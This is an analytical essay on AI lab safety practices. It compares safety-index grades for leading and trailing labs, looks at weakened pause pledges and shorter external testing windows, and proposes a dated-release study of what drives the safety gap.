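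Safety benchmarks give some evidence about how labs handle ordinary misuse. The institute's reviewers found that Alibaba did better than they expected, while Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the other companies. Alibaba's record fits a lab that takes everyday harms seriously but thinks its models are too weak to cause catastrophic ones. Mistral and DeepSeek seem to do little about either. But the benchmarks measure how a model behaves, not how much its developer tested it. Businesses can also add their own controls to Mistral's open models, so the released models may look less safe than the products built on them.

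### Comparing similar labs

The table lists the six trailing labs' traits and their grades for risk assessment. The estimates of lag use different methods. Meta's comes from Epoch AI's general index, while those for DeepSeek and Z.ai come from the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

| Lab | Severe-risk law at home | Flagship weights | Lag behind the frontier | Safety staff | Leader's public view | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
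|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | SB 53 | Closed | 2 months | Two teams of unknown size | Biological weapons a fair concern, deception by AI remote | Yes | D+ |
| xAI | SB 53 | Closed | Unclear | 2 or 3 on major harms for most of 2025 | AI could kill everyone | Yes | D- |
| Mistral | EU AI Act | Open | Unclear | Unknown | Warnings often a distraction | No | F |
| DeepSeek | None | Open | 5 to over 7 months | Unknown | Silent | No | F |
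| Alibaba Cloud | None | Closed | Unclear | Unknown | Rarely mentions extreme risks | No | F |
| Z.ai | None | Open | 4 to 7 months | 10 or more, on product safety | Signed a call to prohibit superintelligence | No | F |

The grades divide most clearly by home country, with both American labs, Meta and xAI, doing better than the other four. But American law isn't the only possible reason, because Meta and xAI also recruit from the same pool of researchers as the leading labs and face the same journalists and investors.

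xAI and Meta make a useful pair. Both are American, have closed flagships, could afford a large safety staff and count as large developers under California's SB 53. Meta named eight organisations that had helped to test Muse Spark or assess its risks, although one was Scale AI, in which Meta had invested. xAI named no outside testers in its report on Grok 4.1. Neither closed weights nor a lack of money can easily explain that difference.

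Comparing Grok 4.1 with Muse Spark can't show whether leadership, staffing or competitive position was responsible for the difference in reporting, because xAI and Meta differ in all three. xAI also published its report on Grok 4.1 in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, while Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, after it did. A fairer comparison would use xAI's first flagship model of 2026. If xAI reports about as much for that model as Meta did for Muse Spark, the law probably accounts for much of the difference between the Grok 4.1 and Muse Spark reports.

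Mistral and DeepSeek share a release policy but operate under different legal systems, so if law had a strong effect, Mistral should report more fully than DeepSeek. Both labs got an F for risk assessment and for safety frameworks, so European law had not produced a visible advantage for Mistral by June 2026.

Comparing Mistral and DeepSeek gives no evidence about the period since European fines became possible, or about anything Mistral may have filed privately. F is the lowest possible grade, so it can hide differences between two weak records. Because both labs publish their weights, the comparison can't show whether openness reduces testing. Alibaba, which works under the same national rules as DeepSeek but keeps its flagship closed, is a better comparison on that question, and it also got an F.

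### Weaker pledges at the leading labs

The most direct evidence of competitive pressure comes from labs at or near the front. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. The reviewers judge that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks.

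Anthropic gave the longest explanation of its reasons. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy then recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

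An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains when the company would still hold back. If it had built, or was about to build, a "highly capable" model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon do the same, it would delay. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had "a significant lead". Anthropic would also delay if all the relevant competitors could already make such an argument, until it matched them. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The policy's July update, version 3.4, still lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

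A lab that keeps a safety promise only while it is ahead is acting much as race models predict when labs can see each other's progress. In those models, the leader takes more care when its lead is wide. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same reason when he told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

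Companies have an interest in blaming competitors for unpopular decisions, and Anthropic had other reasons for its own. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They also note that the old promise was always conditional. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second extended this to any case where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who pushed for the 2026 change makes the same point about the promise, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a stronger impression.

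Anthropic also increased its reporting and now promises a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any existing safeguards. The combination fits a lab under pressure quite well, because a pause would delay its progress by months and regular reports would not.

The other five explanations mostly fail to predict the weaker pledges. The leading labs seem to have larger safety staffs than most competitors, their flagship models are closed, and Amodei's warnings had become more urgent. There are two partial exceptions. SB 53's fines for broken promises give companies a legal reason to remove firm ones. A pause pledge also barely restricts a lab until its models approach the threshold, so a lab might drop the pledge at that point even without a close competitor.

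### Less time for outside testers

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some outside testers say labs now give them much less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new methods, build software suited to the model or repeat failed tests. They can run the tests they already have, but these are least helpful for a model with new abilities.

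The testers who spoke to Axios complained about the cost of computing and about caps on how often they could query a model. Racing is a natural explanation but may not be the only one. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced all of the testers' problems to the voluntary nature of the access. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies, so they can't insist on more time. Labs also keep changing their models until shortly before launch, so a test that starts a month early may cover a version nobody will use. Google, for instance, modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety evaluations, though it documented the changes.

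The testers' accounts are fairly weak evidence of a trend toward shorter testing periods, because Axios gives no figures for particular labs and doesn't name the testers who described them. A dated list of how long each tester had with each model would show whether the trend is real.

### Why pressure on leaders doesn't explain the gap

If racing has made the leading labs less careful, that is a change over time at those labs, whereas the safety gap is a difference between leading and trailing labs. Competition would leave the gap unchanged if it reduced safety work by the same amount everywhere, and would shrink the gap if it affected only the leaders.

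The leading labs compete closely with one another, yet they test far more than the trailing labs. Being under competitive pressure therefore can't by itself explain the difference. Either trailing labs are under even more pressure, or the same pressure reduces their testing more because of small staffs, sceptical leaders or weaker laws. The second possibility seems at least as plausible for a lab such as DeepSeek, which may be too far behind to expect to win.

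The pledges are also poor evidence about most trailing labs because Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have no safety framework to remove a promise from. Of the four labs that the institute criticised for backing away from a pause, only Meta is a trailing lab. To link racing to the gap, researchers would need to find trailing labs that cut tests after a competitor's launch or restored them when competition eased.

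### Changes between two editions of the index

Eight companies appear in both the December 2025 (Winter 2025) and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's grades, which allows a first comparison over time.

| Company | Overall score, December | Overall score, July | Change | Risk assessment, December to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | B to C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | B to C+ |
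| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C+ to C+ |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D to D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D+ to F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D to F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | D to D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | D to F |

Some of these changes look larger in the ranks than in the scores, and others look smaller. In December only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba in eighth. DeepSeek's score then fell slightly more than xAI's, but DeepSeek dropped one place while xAI dropped three.

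The average score gap between the leading labs and these five trailing labs grew from about 1.3 points to 1.5, almost entirely because the trailing labs' scores fell. The leaders' weaker pledges barely affected their totals.

The lower grades for risk assessment may be only weak evidence against the race and weak-model explanations. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models had moved closer to the frontier in cyber ability, so both explanations would predict more testing at DeepSeek and Z.ai, yet both labs fell to an F. Anthropic and OpenAI also fell in the same domain, which suggests that the reviewers had become stricter. Two of the eight December reviewers left and one new reviewer joined. The grades also covered newer models, and reviewers may expect more thorough tests of a more capable model.

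Meta answered the institute's survey for the July edition but not for December, and xAI did the reverse, so some of Meta's rise and xAI's fall may reflect what each company told the institute. The new indicators for incidents and military use can explain only a small part of xAI's fall, because they belong to the current harms domain, where xAI already had an F in December.

A better comparison would have the same reviewers grade old and new evidence together, with dates and company names removed where possible. They could then judge whether the lab or the standard had changed.

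### A study of dated releases

Researchers could learn much more by studying individual model releases instead of whole companies. Nine labs with four major releases a year would provide 36 cases annually. Releases from the same lab resemble each other, so they would provide less evidence than 36 independent cases, but researchers could also compare releases within each lab.

For each release, researchers would record the launch date, the date of the system card and how far the model was behind the best one available that day. They would also record whether the weights were open, who ran the lab and which laws applied. They should count staff by the same method every few months. A confidential survey could ask about tests that a lab ran but didn't publish.

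For each lab, the researchers should record which subjects it tested, how many tests it ran, whether it used a version of the model without refusals, and whether outsiders took part. The institute's grading sheet has five subjects for dangerous capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. xAI and OpenAI would each count as covering four, but in cybersecurity xAI reported two benchmarks, while OpenAI reported several kinds of attack test and brought in three outside organisations.

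The number of days from the end of training to launch would be the best single measure of haste, but labs seldom publish it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that labs publish two durations for every new generation of model: the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the team fixed in advance. It also warns that a review can finish on time and still be wrong, so the durations would measure the opportunity to find problems, not how well anyone looked. Until labs publish them, researchers could ask outside testers when their access began and ended.

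Legal deadlines would provide the clearest before-and-after comparisons. Suppose labs covered by a new law go from reporting on two of the five subjects to reporting on four, while other labs go from one to two. The covered labs added two subjects, but they might have added one without the law, so the best estimate of the law's effect is one subject. This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, which researchers could check over several earlier releases. They should also look for reports that appear just before a deadline, since companies prepare for laws in advance.

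The order of events can help show whether competition reduces testing through small staffs or convenient beliefs. If it works through staffing, a lab should first come under pressure, then stop hiring evaluators, and only later test less. If tests disappear within weeks of a competitor's launch while the team stays the same size, competition is probably acting directly. Researchers should write down such predictions before they collect data, as Fernández Domingos and Han did for their laboratory race experiment, so that readers can tell planned analyses from exploratory ones.

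The Illinois audit requirement should reveal more than New York's RAISE Act, which comes first but may change little at companies already covered by California's similar law. From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the act, and to publish a summary and a redacted report. The institute found no independent review of safety evaluations for any of the nine flagship models it graded in 2026. If audits then appear only at the labs Illinois covers, the law will explain them much better than competition, staffing or belief.
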